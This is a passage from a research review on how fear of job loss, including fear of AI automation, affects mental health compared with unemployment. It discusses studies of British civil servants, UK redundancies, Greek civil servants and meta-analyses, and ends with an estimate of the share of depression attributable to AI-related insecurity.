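A permanent contract may give a pension administrator some protection against the fear of dismissal, but it does little against qualitative job insecurity, such as the fear that software will take over the unusual cases they enjoy working out.

Previous research links both the fear of losing a job and the fear of losing some of its features to worsening health, according to Nawrocka and colleagues. Some comparisons have found that the first fear is more closely related to health and the second to attitudes such as job satisfaction.

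Roll, De Witte and Wang (2023), in *Conceptualization and Validation of the Occupation Insecurity Scale (OCIS)*, found a similar difference when they surveyed 1,373 UK employees about automation. They asked separately about the fear that one's whole occupation will disappear and the fear that its tasks will change significantly. Each fear was related to burnout even after adjusting for the other, but the fear of disappearance was more strongly related. About 45% of employees scored above the midpoint for fear of changed tasks, compared with 17% for fear of disappearance.

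A weaker effect on more than twice as many people could cause as much total harm. However, Roll and colleagues surveyed people only once, so burnt-out employees may have been more pessimistic about the future. Some of their questions about changing tasks also concern training, and a person can expect to need training without expecting the job to get worse.

### What the theories predict for AI

On these theories, worry about AI displacement should be harder to live with than fear of an ordinary layoff, partly because the threat has no date. *Dealing with Uncertain Situations* distinguishes between not knowing facts that are already settled and facing events that are still undecided. In an ordinary downsizing, managers may already have a list of names, and they can end the uncertainty by publishing it. With AI there may be no list, because the employer doesn't know what the software will be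 able to do in three years either. Workers could then spend much longer waiting, and appraisal theory and role theory both attribute the harm to that stage.

AI also threatens whole occupations. Roll and colleagues give the example of food servers. A server who loses a job can apply to another restaurant, but may have to learn a new occupation if restaurants in general automate. When automation spreads across an occupation, workers become less employable, their experience is worth less, and they have fewer ways to respond. In the UK survey, fear that the occupation would disappear was related to burnout even after Roll and colleagues accounted for ordinary job insecurity, both quantitative and qualitative, which is some evidence that this fear is a separate source of strain.

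The third difference is that new public forecasts about AI and jobs appear all the time, whereas a factory closure might produce one announcement and some months of rumours. Each forecast could make the administrator repeat the whole appraisal, even if nothing has changed at their firm. Colleagues who read the same news may also keep one another worried.

There are also good reasons to expect less distress. A threat five years away may feel too remote to worry people. In the 1989 formula, a low likelihood gives a low score however much the person values their job. A threat that millions of people share may also carry less stigma.

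Experiments partly support the point about stigma. Granulo, Fuchs and Puntoni (2019), in *Psychological reactions to human versus robotic job replacement*, found that people would generally prefer other workers to be replaced by humans, but would rather lose their own job to a robot than to another person. Being replaced by a robot threatened their sense of self-worth less than being replaced by a person. According to the Technical University of Munich's *Employees less upset at being replaced by robots than by other people* (2019), the research consisted of 11 scenario studies and surveys with over 2,000 people in Europe and North America, and the pattern also appeared among people who had recently become unemployed.

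Yet the same people saw robots as a greater threat to their economic future. The Rotterdam School of Management attributes this to a belief that people may never match machines' abilities, which would make their skills obsolete. Losing a job to AI might therefore do less damage than an ordinary layoff to a worker's self-esteem, but more to their hopes of earning a living. However, imagining replacement by a robot in a short scenario is very different from expecting it for years.

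Some workers may see AI as a challenge, meaning a demanding situation from which they could gain. In a 1985 study, Folkman and Lazarus asked undergraduates about their emotions before a mid-term exam. Feelings of threat and challenge varied considerably among students facing the same exam, and their appraisals, coping and past grades together explained about 48% of that variation. An administrator who expects to run the new payroll system may likewise feel more excited than afraid. But unlike students, who know when the exam is and roughly what to study, most workers who worry about AI don't know when it might affect their jobs or what to learn to prepare.

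Surveys could help decide between these predictions by comparing workers who think they are equally likely to lose their jobs, some to AI and others to ordinary layoffs. The workers who fear AI should be more distressed if the lack of a known date and the threat to whole occupations matter most. They should be less distressed if it matters more that the loss is distant and carries less stigma, especially when they expect it to be years away and believe they can learn other work.

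## Mental health in the months before a known job loss

To learn whether waiting for a job loss damages mental health, researchers need measurements from before the first rumour. They can't plan to collect these, because nobody knows years ahead which employers will close or shrink. Many studies of factory closures began only after the staff knew what was coming, or had no comparison group. The most useful evidence comes from large surveys that were already under way when some participants' jobs came under threat.

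### The sale of a government department

Whitehall II is a long-running study of the health of British civil servants. It began in late 1985 with 10,308 office staff in 20 London departments, including 666 employees of the Property Services Agency, which designed, built and maintained government buildings. All 666 had completed their first questionnaire by the end of 1986, when their jobs still seemed secure. In early 1988 the press reported that the government would restructure the agency, and by March professional journals were describing its staff as demoralised. That December the government decided to privatise the agency, and a year later the responsible minister forecast "significant" staff cuts. The agency became the first entire civil service department to be privatised.

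Its staff answered a second questionnaire in about 1989, roughly three years before the main sale. *Health effects of anticipation of job change and non-employment* (Ferrie, Shipley and colleagues, 1995) compares 526 of them with 7,607 people in the other 19 departments. The table shows the difference in health between the two groups, after adjustment for age, grade and each person's answers in the first round. A plus sign means worse health at the agency, and an asterisk marks a difference that chance is unlikely to explain.

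| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Rated their own health average or worse | +6.0 points* | −3.6 points |
| Long-standing illness | +3.3 points | −4.7 points |
| Symptoms in the past fortnight, out of 17 | +0.36* | +0.55* |
| Health problems in the past year | +0.12* | +0.09 |
| GHQ-30 score | +0.21 | +0.71 |
| Distressed (5 or more on the GHQ-30) | +1.8 points | +3.9 points |

The men's general health clearly got worse, and both sexes reported more symptoms. Smoking, drinking and exercise changed about as much at the agency as elsewhere, so unhealthier habits don't explain the decline. But scores on a 30-question version of the General Health Questionnaire, which measures psychological distress, did not rise significantly in either sex. Ferrie and colleagues suggested that being unemployed might be more likely to cause psychological distress than expecting to be. They also thought that men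 might tend to react to the threat of job loss with physical symptoms and women with psychological ones.

The study was too small to rule out either no effect on distress or a fairly large one. Based on the published margins of error, the true change in the share of distressed men could be anywhere from a fall of about 3 percentage points to a rise of about 6. For women, of whom only 116 worked at the agency, the range is from a fall of 4 points to a rise of 12. In later interviews, most of the workforce remembered the period as one of great stress and anxiety, with many rumours and little solid information. But people who already know the outcome may remember the period as worse than it was.

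Ferrie, Shipley and colleagues (1998), in *An uncertain future*, followed up 530 of the agency's staff shortly before the sale. Self-reported illness and physical risk factors had tended to rise among them compared with staff in other departments, and both men and women had gained more weight for their height. Over 40% of the civil servants in those other departments were expecting a transfer to a semi-independent executive agency or had already been through one, which probably narrowed the gap.

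Ferrie, Shipley and colleagues (1998) also studied those transfers in a larger group of 7,419 civil servants, in *The health effects of major organisational change and job insecurity*. Among men who thought a transfer possible or probable, 24% scored as distressed, compared with 18% of men with no transfer planned. The odds ratio was about 1.5 after adjusting for earlier health. Among women, about 26% were distressed in both groups. The threat was vaguer than the one at the Property Services Agency, but it covered about 1,200 men instead of 410, so the earlier study may have been too small to detect an effect on men. However, the civil servants themselves reported whether a transfer was likely, and distressed men may be more inclined to think so.

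The government sold the design and construction side of the Property Services Agency to the building company Tarmac in December 1992. Fewer than a tenth of the study's participants went to work for Tarmac. *Employment status and health after privatisation in white collar civil servants* (Ferrie, Martikainen and colleagues, 2001) reports on 539 of the original 666 participants, who were questioned eighteen months after the privatisation. Distress now differed by employment status. Compared with people in secure new jobs, those in insecure new jobs scored 1.56 points higher on the GHQ-12, and unemployed people scored 1.25 points higher. People who had left paid work for good scored about the same as the securely employed.

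The 2001 study had no outside controls, so these comparisons are all between people who went through privatisation. People with worse outcomes had also been less healthy in 1986, although adjusting for this made little difference. If the figures are roughly right, a new job relieved distress only when people thought the job was secure.

### The year before a redundancy

*The Mental Health and Labor Market Effects of Anticipating Job Loss* (Miele, 2024), a larger and more recent study, did find a rise in distress before the job ended. Miele used a British survey of about 40,000 people a year to identify 1,479 who lost a job through redundancy between 2009 and 2019. The study is a working paper and does not appear to have come out in a journal.

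Under UK law, a redundancy is a job loss that happens because a firm or part of it closes, or because the firm no longer needs a particular kind of work. An employer who cuts only some jobs is not allowed to choose people because of their health. This makes redundancies more useful than dismissals in general for research on job loss and mental health, since an employer might dismiss someone because depression had affected their work.

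Miele used a method called difference-in-differences. For example, if the average mental health score falls from 48 to 46 between two interviews among people about to lose their jobs, and from 50 to 49.5 among people who keep theirs, the estimated effect of the approaching job loss is the 2-point fall minus the 0.5-point fall, or 1.5 points. The groups can start at different levels, but the method assumes that without the threat both would have lost 0.5 points. Nobody can observe that directly, but Miele found no sign that the groups' scores had changed differently in earlier years, and weighted the people who stayed employed to resemble the others in age, pay, education, industry and other respects.

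In the years before a redundancy, about 20% of the workers who would lose their jobs thought this was likely to happen in the next 12 months. At the last interview before the redundancy, 43% did. Their mental health worsened at the same time. Miele measured it with the SF-12 mental component score, where higher is better, and counted anyone below 36 as severely distressed.

| At the last interview before redundancy | People | Change in score | Change in severe distress |
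|---|---|---|---|
| Expected to lose the job | 245 | −3.3 | +11 points |
| Did not expect to | 324 | −0.1 | No clear change |
| Everyone, whatever they expected | 1,145 | −1.2 | +3 points |

(The survey asks about expectations only every other year, so the first two groups add up to about half of the third.)

Among people who expected to lose their jobs, the share in severe distress roughly doubled, rising 11 percentage points from about 10% a year earlier. People who didn't expect the loss showed no such rise, even though their jobs were about to end too. Miele concludes that expecting the loss causes the harm. The results also hold when the GHQ replaces the SF-12, and when the comparison group is people who lost their jobs three or more years later.

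The 11-point figure is harder to interpret than the 3-point one because it depends on sorting people by what they expected. Depression tends to make people pessimistic, so someone at a failing firm who becomes depressed after a divorce may be more likely than a colleague to tell an interviewer that they expect to lose their job. That answer would put them in the "expected" group and raise its average distress, although the divorce caused the depression. Difference-in-differences doesn't remove this reverse causation because the expectation and the distress were measured in the same interview. The people who foresaw their redundancy had, if anything, slightly better mental health a year earlier than those who didn't, so they weren't generally gloomier. But they could still have become depressed for other reasons during the year.

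The 3-point figure avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on what people expected. It compares everyone who was about to lose a job with people who were not, and divorce is about as likely in both groups. But it averages people who were worried with people who had no idea, so it understates the effect on those who were worried. Judging by its margin of error, the true figure is probably between 1 and 5 points.

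The two figures appear consistent by a rough calculation that Miele does not make. The share of people expecting to lose their jobs rose by 23 percentage points. If that rise accounts for the whole 3-point increase in severe distress, each newly worried person's risk of severe distress must have risen by about 13 points (3 divided by 0.23), which is close to 11. This assumes that the approaching redundancy harmed people only by making them expect it, but firms in trouble may also freeze pay or give staff extra work.

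Miele used a machine-learning method to compare the decline in mental health before redundancy across groups. Income mattered most, with a larger decline among people who earned more. The decline was also larger for the middle-aged, graduates and people with mortgages. More surprisingly, it was larger where vacancies were plentiful and unemployment was low, although workers there should find it easier to get another job. The subgroups are small, so these patterns are best treated as leads for further research. Workers' partners showed no decline in mental health before the redundancy.

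If distress rises before people lose their jobs, many studies of job loss will have underestimated its total harm. Suppose someone's mental health score falls from 50 to 47 while they wait, and to 46 once they are out of work. A researcher who starts from 47 will conclude that losing the job lowered the score by 1 point, when the whole episode lowered it by 4. The same problem might help explain the mild result of a study that looked only at job losses Dutch workers had not expected. *The short-run effects of unexpected job loss on health* (Been, Suari-Andreu and Knoef, 2025) found no immediate decline in mental or physical health, and fewer headaches and less fatigue.

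*Job Loss and Mental Health* (Bargain, Hérault and Nettle, 2026) found little sign that people who see a job loss coming suffer early and recover sooner. It used 22 years of Australian survey data on 14,195 people. The survey asked participants to estimate their own chance of losing their jobs. Those who found new work after a job loss recovered fully and fairly quickly, and having expected the loss made no meaningful difference to their recovery.

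### Leaving in time

Expecting a redundancy gives people time to look for another job. About half the people in Miele's sample moved to a new job without a spell of unemployment. Those who had expected the loss were 10 percentage points more likely to do so than those who had not.

In the first year, the people who became unemployed worked 29 fewer hours a week and earned just over £2,000 a month less than they otherwise would have. Miele estimates that moving in time would have let them keep 22 of those hours and about £1,400 of that income, or at least 70% of each loss. It would also have lowered their risk of severe distress by 7 or 8 percentage points (the paper gives both figures), about as much as becoming unemployed had raised it.

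People who found a new job before losing the old one had been just as distressed beforehand as those who didn't, so worry did not stop them from finding work. Afterwards their mental health was better than before their old job was at risk, perhaps because many of them liked the new job more.

The estimates for people who moved in time are less reliable than those for people who waited. Those who moved were more likely to be married and to have degrees, and had earned about £335 a month more. Miele adjusted for these differences and for the number of vacancies in each industry, but no survey can record everything that helps someone find a job quickly. For example, a person whose confidence was already returning might interview better.

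Even if Miele's estimates are right, the mental health benefit of foresight is smaller than the harm associated with it. Foresight made people 10 percentage points more likely to avoid unemployment, and avoiding unemployment lowered the risk of severe distress by about 7 points. On average, foresight therefore prevented severe distress after the job ended in about 0.7% of the people who had it. Before the job ended, it was associated with severe distress in an extra 11%. That 11% could be several times too high and still be much larger than 0.7%. This comparison leaves out the financial effects of foresight, which might matter more to many people than a bad year. Both the financial and the mental health effects bear on how much notice the law should require.

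### Greek civil servants awaiting relocation

Much larger effects appear in a study from Greece during its debt crisis. Under a 2012 law, the government could move civil servants to other posts around the country on 75% of their salary, reassess them, and then dismiss some of them. About two months after the announcement, Nella, Panagopoulou and colleagues (2015), in *Consequences of Job Insecurity on the Psychological and Physical Health*, interviewed 36 administrators at the Aristotle University of Thessaloniki who had been listed for this scheme, 36 of their colleagues who had not, and 28 administrators at a hospital.

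Of the 36 people on the list, 35 (97%) scored above a cut-off for anxiety and 31 (86%) above one for depression. Of the 64 people in the other two groups, 16 (25%) scored above the cut-off for anxiety and 2 (3%) above the one for depression. People on the list also slept less, smoked more and took more painkillers. Their colleagues at the university were no more distressed than the hospital staff, so the threat did not seem to affect those who worked alongside them, at least in the first few months.

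Only 37% of the people on the list agreed to take part, and the most distressed may have been the most willing. That probably doesn't fully explain the difference in anxiety, because even if all 61 people who declined had been free of anxiety, 36% of those on the list would have been anxious, compared with 25% in the comparison groups. A bigger weakness is that Nella and colleagues had no measurements from before the announcement. The people on the list had considerably less education than the comparison groups, and may have been less well off or more anxious to begin with.

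The threat was also unusually severe, since the people on the list faced a pay cut and a possible move to another part of the country, followed by possible dismissal during an economic depression. The study is good evidence that a severe and personal threat can distress people within weeks, but its percentages are a poor guide to the effects of milder threats.

### Workers who keep their jobs

The redundancies that Miele studied all went ahead, but other studies cover workers who kept their jobs through a round of cuts. Reichert and Tauchmann (2017) found that staff cuts in the German private sector harmed the mental health of the workers who remained. According to Miele, the effect was about a third as large as the average decline before a British redundancy. In Denmark, Cottini and Ghinetti (2018) found that the fear of job loss caused by staff cuts had an effect about as large as the average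 British decline. The German figure may be smaller because it covers all the remaining workers, including those who never felt at risk.

The harm may also take time to appear in medical records. Ahammer, Grübl and Winter-Ebmer (2023) used such records to follow people who had kept their jobs when others were cut. Their use of psychotherapy rose only after about six months, and their mental health diagnoses after about eighteen. Researchers who rely on medical records can therefore miss distress during the waiting period, or attribute it to the job loss that followed.

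Fear is unlikely to be the only thing that harms survivors, who often take over the work of colleagues who have left and may also miss them. An older British study comes closer to isolating the effect of the threat. Jenkins and colleagues questioned 321 journalists a month after all of them had received notice of redundancy. The employer then withdrew the threat, and three months later the journalists were significantly less distressed. However, the study had no comparison group, so they might have felt better by then anyway.

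The British survey gives partial evidence of how often such fears are mistaken, which matters a great deal for AI. People who expected to lose their jobs were three times as likely as others to have a gap in paid work before their next interview, so their fears had some predictive value, but most could still have been mistaken. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 workers expect to lose their jobs, and that 12% of them have a gap in paid work within a year, compared with 4% of the other 900. Then 88 of the 100 worried workers don't have a gap, and 36 of the 48 workers who do have one didn't expect to lose their jobs.

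Most people in Miele's data also did not expect their redundancy. Even at the last interview before it, 57% did not think they were likely to lose their jobs. For some of them, that interview was almost a year earlier, when there may have been no warning signs. Graduates and high earners were no better than others at predicting it. At the Property Services Agency, where everyone had read about the sale, the staff's fears were better founded. By 1994, 43% of the original group were no longer in paid work, although some had retired and did not want another job.

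### How far this carries over to AI

Some workers will face a threat from AI just like the ones in these studies. If the payroll administrator's employer announced that it would close the payroll office next spring because software could do the work, the job loss would count as a redundancy under UK law, because the firm would no longer need that kind of work. Miele's estimates should then apply fairly directly. They may even understate the effect, since it seemed to be larger for better-paid staff and AI threatens many well-paid office jobs.

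Most people who worry about AI have had no such announcement. Everyone in Miele's main group went on to lose their job, usually within a year of the interview, whereas employers in exposed occupations have so far not laid people off in large numbers. So if 30% of workers in a poll expect AI to replace them, it doesn't follow that 11% of those workers have become severely distressed as a result. Workers who kept their jobs through job cuts are better evidence about fears that don't come true, although they too had seen colleagues leave. The average effect on them in Germany was much smaller.

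The studies also cover short periods. The British workers' expectations and mental health both stayed flat until the final year, so the data can't show what happens to someone who spends five years expecting to lose their job. The harm might build up, or the person might get used to the idea.

The difference in certainty is smaller than it looks. *Mitigating Physiological Responses to Layoff Threat*, a study of ways to help people cope with layoffs, distinguishes anticipated job loss, where a worker has received notice and knows the date, from job insecurity, where they only feel that the job is at risk. Most of Miele's workers probably belonged in the second category when they were interviewed, even though the researcher knows that their jobs ended. The law required at most 12 weeks' notice, so if the interviews were spread evenly over the year before the redundancy, fewer than a quarter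 of them took place during the notice period. Most of those who expected to lose their jobs must have been relying on rumours or other signs of trouble, as the staff of the Property Services Agency did for years. In that respect, their position was much like that of someone who has just heard that the finance department is testing an AI system.

However, the threat to their jobs was local, and about half of the people in Miele's sample found other work in time. Changing employers helps less when a whole occupation is at risk, so Miele's estimate of the benefit of leaving early is probably too high for workers who rightly fear this.

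## Is insecurity as harmful as unemployment?

For insecure workers in general, the better comparisons suggest that unemployment harms mental health more per person than insecurity does. Insecurity seems to do as much harm only when someone is nearly certain of losing the job. Researchers often claim that fearing the loss of a job is as bad for mental health as losing it, and Miele's British estimates fit this claim, but they cover only people whose jobs were actually about to end. Insecurity could still cause more distress in total than unemployment because it affects many more people.

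### The meta-analysis behind the claim

Kim and von dem Knesebeck tested this claim, which they took from Jacobson's role theory. They pooled 20 cohorts from studies published between 2005 and 2014 that measured depressive symptoms some time after measuring insecurity or unemployment. The odds of later depressive symptoms were 1.29 times as high for insecure workers as for secure workers (95% confidence interval 1.06 to 1.57), and 1.19 times as high for unemployed people as for employed people (1.11 to 1.28). Kim and von dem Knesebeck concluded that insecurity poses a risk comparable to that of unemployment, and perhaps slightly greater.

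The difference between the odds ratios for insecurity (1.29) and unemployment (1.19) could easily be due to chance. A rough calculation from the two confidence intervals suggests that the odds ratio for insecurity could be anywhere from 12% lower to 34% higher than the one for unemployment.

The insecurity figure also comes from only six cohorts, three of which showed a statistically significant effect, compared with 11 of the 14 unemployment cohorts. The six odds ratios ranged from 0.99 (no effect) to 1.98. Kim and von dem Knesebeck estimated that 89% of the variation between them reflected real differences between the studies rather than chance (76% for unemployment), so 1.29 is an average of very different results. Because the published data were unsuitable for pooling, they left out two studies that found no significant link between insecurity and depressive symptoms. They therefore expect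 the true effect of insecurity to be somewhat lower than 1.29. Correcting for publication bias lowered both averages by about the same amount, to 1.23 for insecurity and 1.13 for unemployment.

A bigger problem is that nine of the 14 studies measured unemployment by whether people had lost a job in the past, and many of those people may have found another one since. In one American cohort, the two surveys were 11 years apart. Someone who was laid off in 1996, found work in 1997 and felt fine in 2005 would count as evidence that unemployment does little lasting harm, but the surveys would not have measured how they felt while out of work. The researchers also adjusted for whether people had a job at the second survey, which removes part of the harm of job loss from the estimate.

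The table shows how the odds ratios change with the choice of studies.

| Studies | Insecurity | Unemployment |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1.29 | 1.19 |
| Took earlier health into account | 1.29 | 1.12 |
| Europe | 1.58 | 1.82 |
| United States | 1.06 | 1.13 |
| Elsewhere | 1.55 | 1.89 |
| Measured a past job loss | – | 1.12 |
| Measured total time unemployed | – | 1.41 |
| Measured unbroken unemployment | – | 3.31 |

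People who had stayed unemployed throughout had more than three times the odds of depressive symptoms. That estimate comes from two studies, one of 150 people in Japan and one of pregnant women in Sweden, so the exact figure is unreliable. But people who were still out of work very likely felt worse than people who had once lost a job.

Unemployment also has the higher odds ratio in every region, but the lower one overall. This is possible because the American studies, which found small effects of both insecurity and unemployment, have more weight in the unemployment average. By a rough calculation that is not in Kim and von dem Knesebeck's paper, the unemployment average would be about 1.44 if its studies had the same regional mix as the insecurity studies. This figure is also uncertain, because the European estimate of 1.82 has a confidence interval from 1.07 to 3.11. Kim and von dem Knesebeck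 suggest that Americans may find new jobs more easily than Europeans, and note that most of the American studies measured past job loss.

One row of the table does favour the claim. People in poor mental health are more likely to lose their jobs, and the three unemployment studies that did not adjust for earlier health had an average odds ratio of 1.98, compared with 1.12 for the other 11. All six insecurity studies adjusted for earlier health, so on this point the fair comparison is 1.29 for insecurity against 1.12 for unemployment. However, most of those 11 unemployment studies measured past job loss, so they probably understate the harm of being unemployed now.

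### Measuring both in the same people

Some of these problems disappear if researchers measure insecurity and unemployment in the same sample. Kim and von dem Knesebeck, in *Is an insecure job better for health than having no job* (2015), reviewed 13 studies that did so, with 91,085 participants in total. Insecurity and unemployment each had a statistically significant link with worse health in 16 of 24 comparisons across various health outcomes. For mental health alone, each had such a link in 11 of 14 comparisons.

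The apparent tie doesn't show that insecurity and unemployment are equally harmful, because a count of significant results doesn't measure the size of the effects, and significance depends partly on sample size. Kim and von dem Knesebeck judged the studies too different in design and measurement to pool. Nine of the 14 mental health comparisons also come from just three German surveys that questioned people once, so those nine can't show whether the distress came before or after the insecurity or the job loss.

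The studies that followed people over time suggest, on balance, that unemployment is worse. In a 16-year British study of 10,494 people, insecure employment was associated with GHQ scores 1.11 points worse and unemployment with scores 2.21 points worse. Among 5,994 older Americans, losing a job predicted depressive symptoms but feeling insecure did not. Among former staff of the Property Services Agency, however, those in insecure new jobs were slightly more distressed than those who were unemployed, though the groups were small.

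Insecurity and unemployment may also affect mood differently. In one of the German surveys (2,510 people), insecure workers and unemployed people had the same average anxiety score (2.6), but unemployed people had a higher average depression score (3.6 against 2.9). A threat could plausibly cause mainly worry, and a loss more low mood as well, but a single survey is weak evidence for that.

Some researchers measure job insecurity by contract type instead of asking people how secure they feel. *Fixed-term contract positions, unemployment and mental ill health*, a Danish cohort study, compared workers on fixed-term contracts with unemployed people and found no significant difference in rates of psychiatric treatment in any of 16 analyses. This is only indirect evidence about fear of job loss, because a worker on a fixed-term contract may be confident of renewal, while a payroll administrator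 with a permanent contract may be worried.

Unemployment seems worse than insecurity for the most serious outcomes. In an American study of 25,413 people, included in the 2015 review, unemployed people had 2.26 times the odds of dying during the follow-up, while insecure workers had no higher odds than secure ones (0.95). *Employment and working conditions and risk of suicidal behaviors* (2026), a meta-analysis of longitudinal studies, found that the risk of suicide was 2.27 times as high after job loss (confidence interval 1.12 to 4.61) and 1.64 times as high with job insecurity (1.36 to 1.96). The intervals overlap, and the researchers rated the certainty of the evidence as moderate for job loss and low for insecurity.

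### Newer estimates of the effect of unemployment

Two newer meta-analyses found an effect of unemployment larger than 1.19. Gedikli, Miraglia and colleagues (2022), in *The relationship between unemployment and wellbeing*, pooled 29 longitudinal studies and found that unemployed people's mental health was 0.22 standard deviations worse than employed people's. Sterud, Lunde and colleagues (2025), in *Mental health effects of unemployment and re-employment*, pooled a partly different set of studies and found a difference of 0.19 standard deviations (0.08 to 0.30), but rated the certainty of this evidence as low.

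The odds ratios can be compared with these figures by multiplying their natural logarithms by 0.55, which gives approximate standardised mean differences if symptom scores roughly follow a bell curve. The odds ratio of 1.29 for insecurity becomes 0.14 (0.03 to 0.25), and the 1.19 for unemployment becomes 0.10. The newer estimates for unemployment are therefore about twice the older one and somewhat larger than the estimate for insecurity, although the confidence intervals overlap.

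The comparison groups also differ. Researchers compare insecure workers with secure ones, but usually compare unemployed people with everyone who has a job, including those who fear losing it. This makes unemployment look slightly less harmful than it is. If a fifth of employed people feel insecure and their mental health is 0.14 standard deviations worse as a result, the correction is about 0.03 standard deviations.

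How long people are out of work matters much more. Across all measures of wellbeing, Gedikli and colleagues found a gap of 0.32 standard deviations between employed and unemployed people. For people who had been unemployed for more than a year or two, the gap was 0.76, or 0.53 without two estimates that came from a less reliable type of statistic. Some of this may be because unhappy people take longer to find work, since they also found that poor wellbeing leads to unemployment. Even so, the lower figure is well above any of the pooled estimates for insecurity.

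Getting a new job seems to undo much of the damage. Sterud and colleagues found that symptoms fell by 0.19 standard deviations after people found work, and by 0.27 in studies that compared their improvement with another group's. But the benefit depends on how secure the job is, and a very insecure job can be about as bad as having no job. IZA World of Labor describes a study of people who moved into work in Australia, Canada, Switzerland and Britain. Those who took very secure jobs became much less distressed, while those who took very insecure ones improved far less or not at all. Unemployed Australian men who took very insecure jobs became more distressed than they had been without work.

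### How likely the loss is, and what would follow it

Two economists used German data to test whether people's expectations matter more than whether they have a job. Knabe and Rätzel (2010), in *Better an insecure job than no job at all?*, analysed 20 years of a survey that asked workers how concerned they were about their job security, and asked unemployed people how easy it would be to find a suitable job. The table gives their within-person estimates of the change in life satisfaction, relative to having a job and no concerns about losing it. (The units are log-odds, so the figures are mainly useful for comparison with each other.)

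| Situation | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Employed, somewhat concerned | −0.40 | −0.34 |
| Employed, very concerned | −0.89 | −0.65 |
| Unemployed, finding a job would be easy | −0.35 | −0.27 |
| Unemployed, finding a job would be difficult | −1.50 | −1.10 |
| Unemployed, finding a job would be almost impossible | −1.87 | −1.33 |

Knabe and Rätzel emphasise their finding that unemployed people who expected to find work easily were more satisfied than workers who were very concerned about their jobs, although the estimate for women is imprecise. But unemployed people who thought finding a job would be difficult lost about 1.7 times as much satisfaction as very concerned workers, and those who thought it almost impossible lost about twice as much. An insecure job is therefore worse than unemployment only for people who are confident they won't be unemployed for long.

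The very concerned workers also had good reason to worry. Knabe and Rätzel estimated that more than half of them would lose their current job involuntarily within ten years, compared with about 20% of workers who weren't concerned.

*Job Insecurity, Employability, Unemployment and Well-Being* (Green, 2009) examines both distress and life satisfaction, which are different outcomes, using seven years of Australian survey data. Workers estimated their chance of losing their job in the next 12 months and their chance of then finding one at least as good. Unemployed people estimated their chance of finding a suitable job. The mental health scale runs from 0 to 100, with a standard deviation of about 16, and the life satisfaction scale runs from 0 to 10. The table compares people with average job prospects to people who are sure they will keep their job and could replace it if they lost it.

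| | Certain to lose job within a year | Unemployed |
|---|---|---|
| Mental health, men | −4.05 | −3.33 |
| Mental health, women | −2.10 | −2.26 |
| Life satisfaction, men | −0.38 | −0.39 |
| Life satisfaction, women | −0.32 | −0.27 |

The claim holds up well here. These are also within-person estimates, but they describe workers who are certain they will lose their jobs, and few people are. The average worker in the sample put the chance at about 10%, which was also the most common answer among those who thought there was any risk.

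Green assumes that harm rises in proportion to the perceived risk of job loss. On that assumption, a 10% chance of job loss lowers a man's mental health score by about 0.4 points, an eighth of the effect of unemployment. A man would have to put his chance of losing his job at about 80% to feel as bad as an unemployed man, and a woman would have to be certain of losing hers. The assumption may be wrong, since going from no risk to a 10% risk could be more upsetting than going from 50% to 60%. But it would have to be very wrong for an ordinary level of insecurity to be as harmful as unemployment.

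IZA World of Labor goes further, claiming from the same research that a 50% chance of losing one's job is nearly as harmful as unemployment, even for people sure of finding another job as good. In Green's working paper, that chance lowers a man's mental health score by about 2.0 points. Unemployment lowers it by 2.5 points if he is certain to find a suitable job within a year and by 5.0 points if he has no hope of finding one, so the claim is roughly right only when the comparison is with the most hopeful unemployed men.

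Mixing up these groups can also bias a comparison the other way. Kim and von dem Knesebeck's 2015 review gives Green's results for men as a loss of 5.1 points for insecurity and 8.0 for unemployment, both from a version of the model that does not fully remove stable differences between people. But the 5.1 is for men certain to lose their job and certain to find another as good, while the 8.0 is for unemployed men with no hope of a job. Comparing the most employable insecure workers with the most pessimistic unemployed men makes unemployment look worse.

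Job prospects strongly affect both unemployed people and insecure workers, and may matter more than the difference between the two groups. In *Unpacking the misery multiplier*, the published version of the research, Green (2011) reports that going from no chance of finding a job to certainty of finding one reduces the harm of unemployment by about three-quarters. For employed men, the same change in employability reduces the harm of insecurity by more than half.

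The chance of finding another job matters for workers who expect AI to automate their whole occupation. In the working paper, a man who is certain he will lose his job has a drop in life satisfaction of 0.23 points if he is sure he can replace it, and 0.64 points if he is sure he can't. Poor prospects also make unemployment worse, with a drop of 0.77 points for an unemployed man who has no hope of finding a job.

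### Adding up the harm

The total harm of insecurity and of unemployment can be compared with the attributable fraction, which epidemiologists use to estimate a risk factor's share of all cases of an illness:

Attributable fraction = p(RR − 1) / [1 + p(RR − 1)]

Here p is the share of people exposed to the risk factor, and RR (the risk ratio) is their risk of the illness divided by everyone else's.

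Suppose that AI makes 19% of workers feel insecure, as in the survey evidence discussed later, and that their risk of depressive symptoms is 1.29 times that of secure workers. If 10% of secure workers have such symptoms, then among 1,000 workers, about 24.5 of the 190 insecure ones would have symptoms, compared with 19 if they felt secure. Of the 810 secure workers, 81 would have symptoms. The 5.5 extra cases are 5.2% of the total of 105.5, which matches the result of the formula.

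If 4.5% of people are unemployed and their risk ratio is 1.19, unemployment accounts for 0.85% of cases of depression. On these figures, job insecurity causes about six times as much depression as unemployment, because it affects four times as many people and Kim and von dem Knesebeck's odds ratio for it is higher. The result depends heavily on the odds ratios.

| Odds ratios used | Share of cases due to insecurity | Share due to unemployment |
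|---|---|---|
| Kim and von dem Knesebeck's averages (1.29 and 1.19) | 5.2% | 0.85% |
| Lower ends of their ranges (1.06 and 1.11) | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| Upper ends of their ranges (1.57 and 1.28) | 9.8% | 1.2% |

Sterud and colleagues' newer estimate for unemployment, 0.19 standard deviations, corresponds to an odds ratio of about 1.4, which would raise the share due to unemployment to 1.8%. That is still well below 5.2%, but above the 1.1% at the lower end for insecurity. To match the 5.2%, unemployment would need a risk ratio of about 2.2, which is plausible for people who have been out of work for years but too high for unemployed people on average.

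The calculation assumes that insecurity causes the extra depression. If depressed people are also more likely to feel insecure, some of the 5.2% would remain even if every job became safe. The formula also works best when insecure and secure workers are otherwise alike, and it is only approximate with odds ratios adjusted for differences between them.

It also treats odds ratios as risk ratios, which exaggerates the result. If 10% of secure workers have depressive symptoms, an odds ratio of 1.29 corresponds to a risk ratio of 1.25, and the share due to insecurity falls from 5.2% to 4.6%. If 20% of secure workers have symptoms, the share falls to 4.0%. This exaggeration matters less than the uncertainty in the odds ratio.

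The most doubtful assumption is that worry about AI does as much harm as other job insecurity. The data behind the 1.29 were collected from six cohorts between 1983 and 2006, when few workers can have been thinking about AI. If most people who worry about AI expect to lose their jobs in five years and see little risk this year, Green's results suggest a much smaller effect. Some of them would feel insecure even without AI, because their employer is struggling or their contract is about to end. If that is true of a third of the 19%, the share of depression due to AI is about 3.5%, even if all the other assumptions hold.

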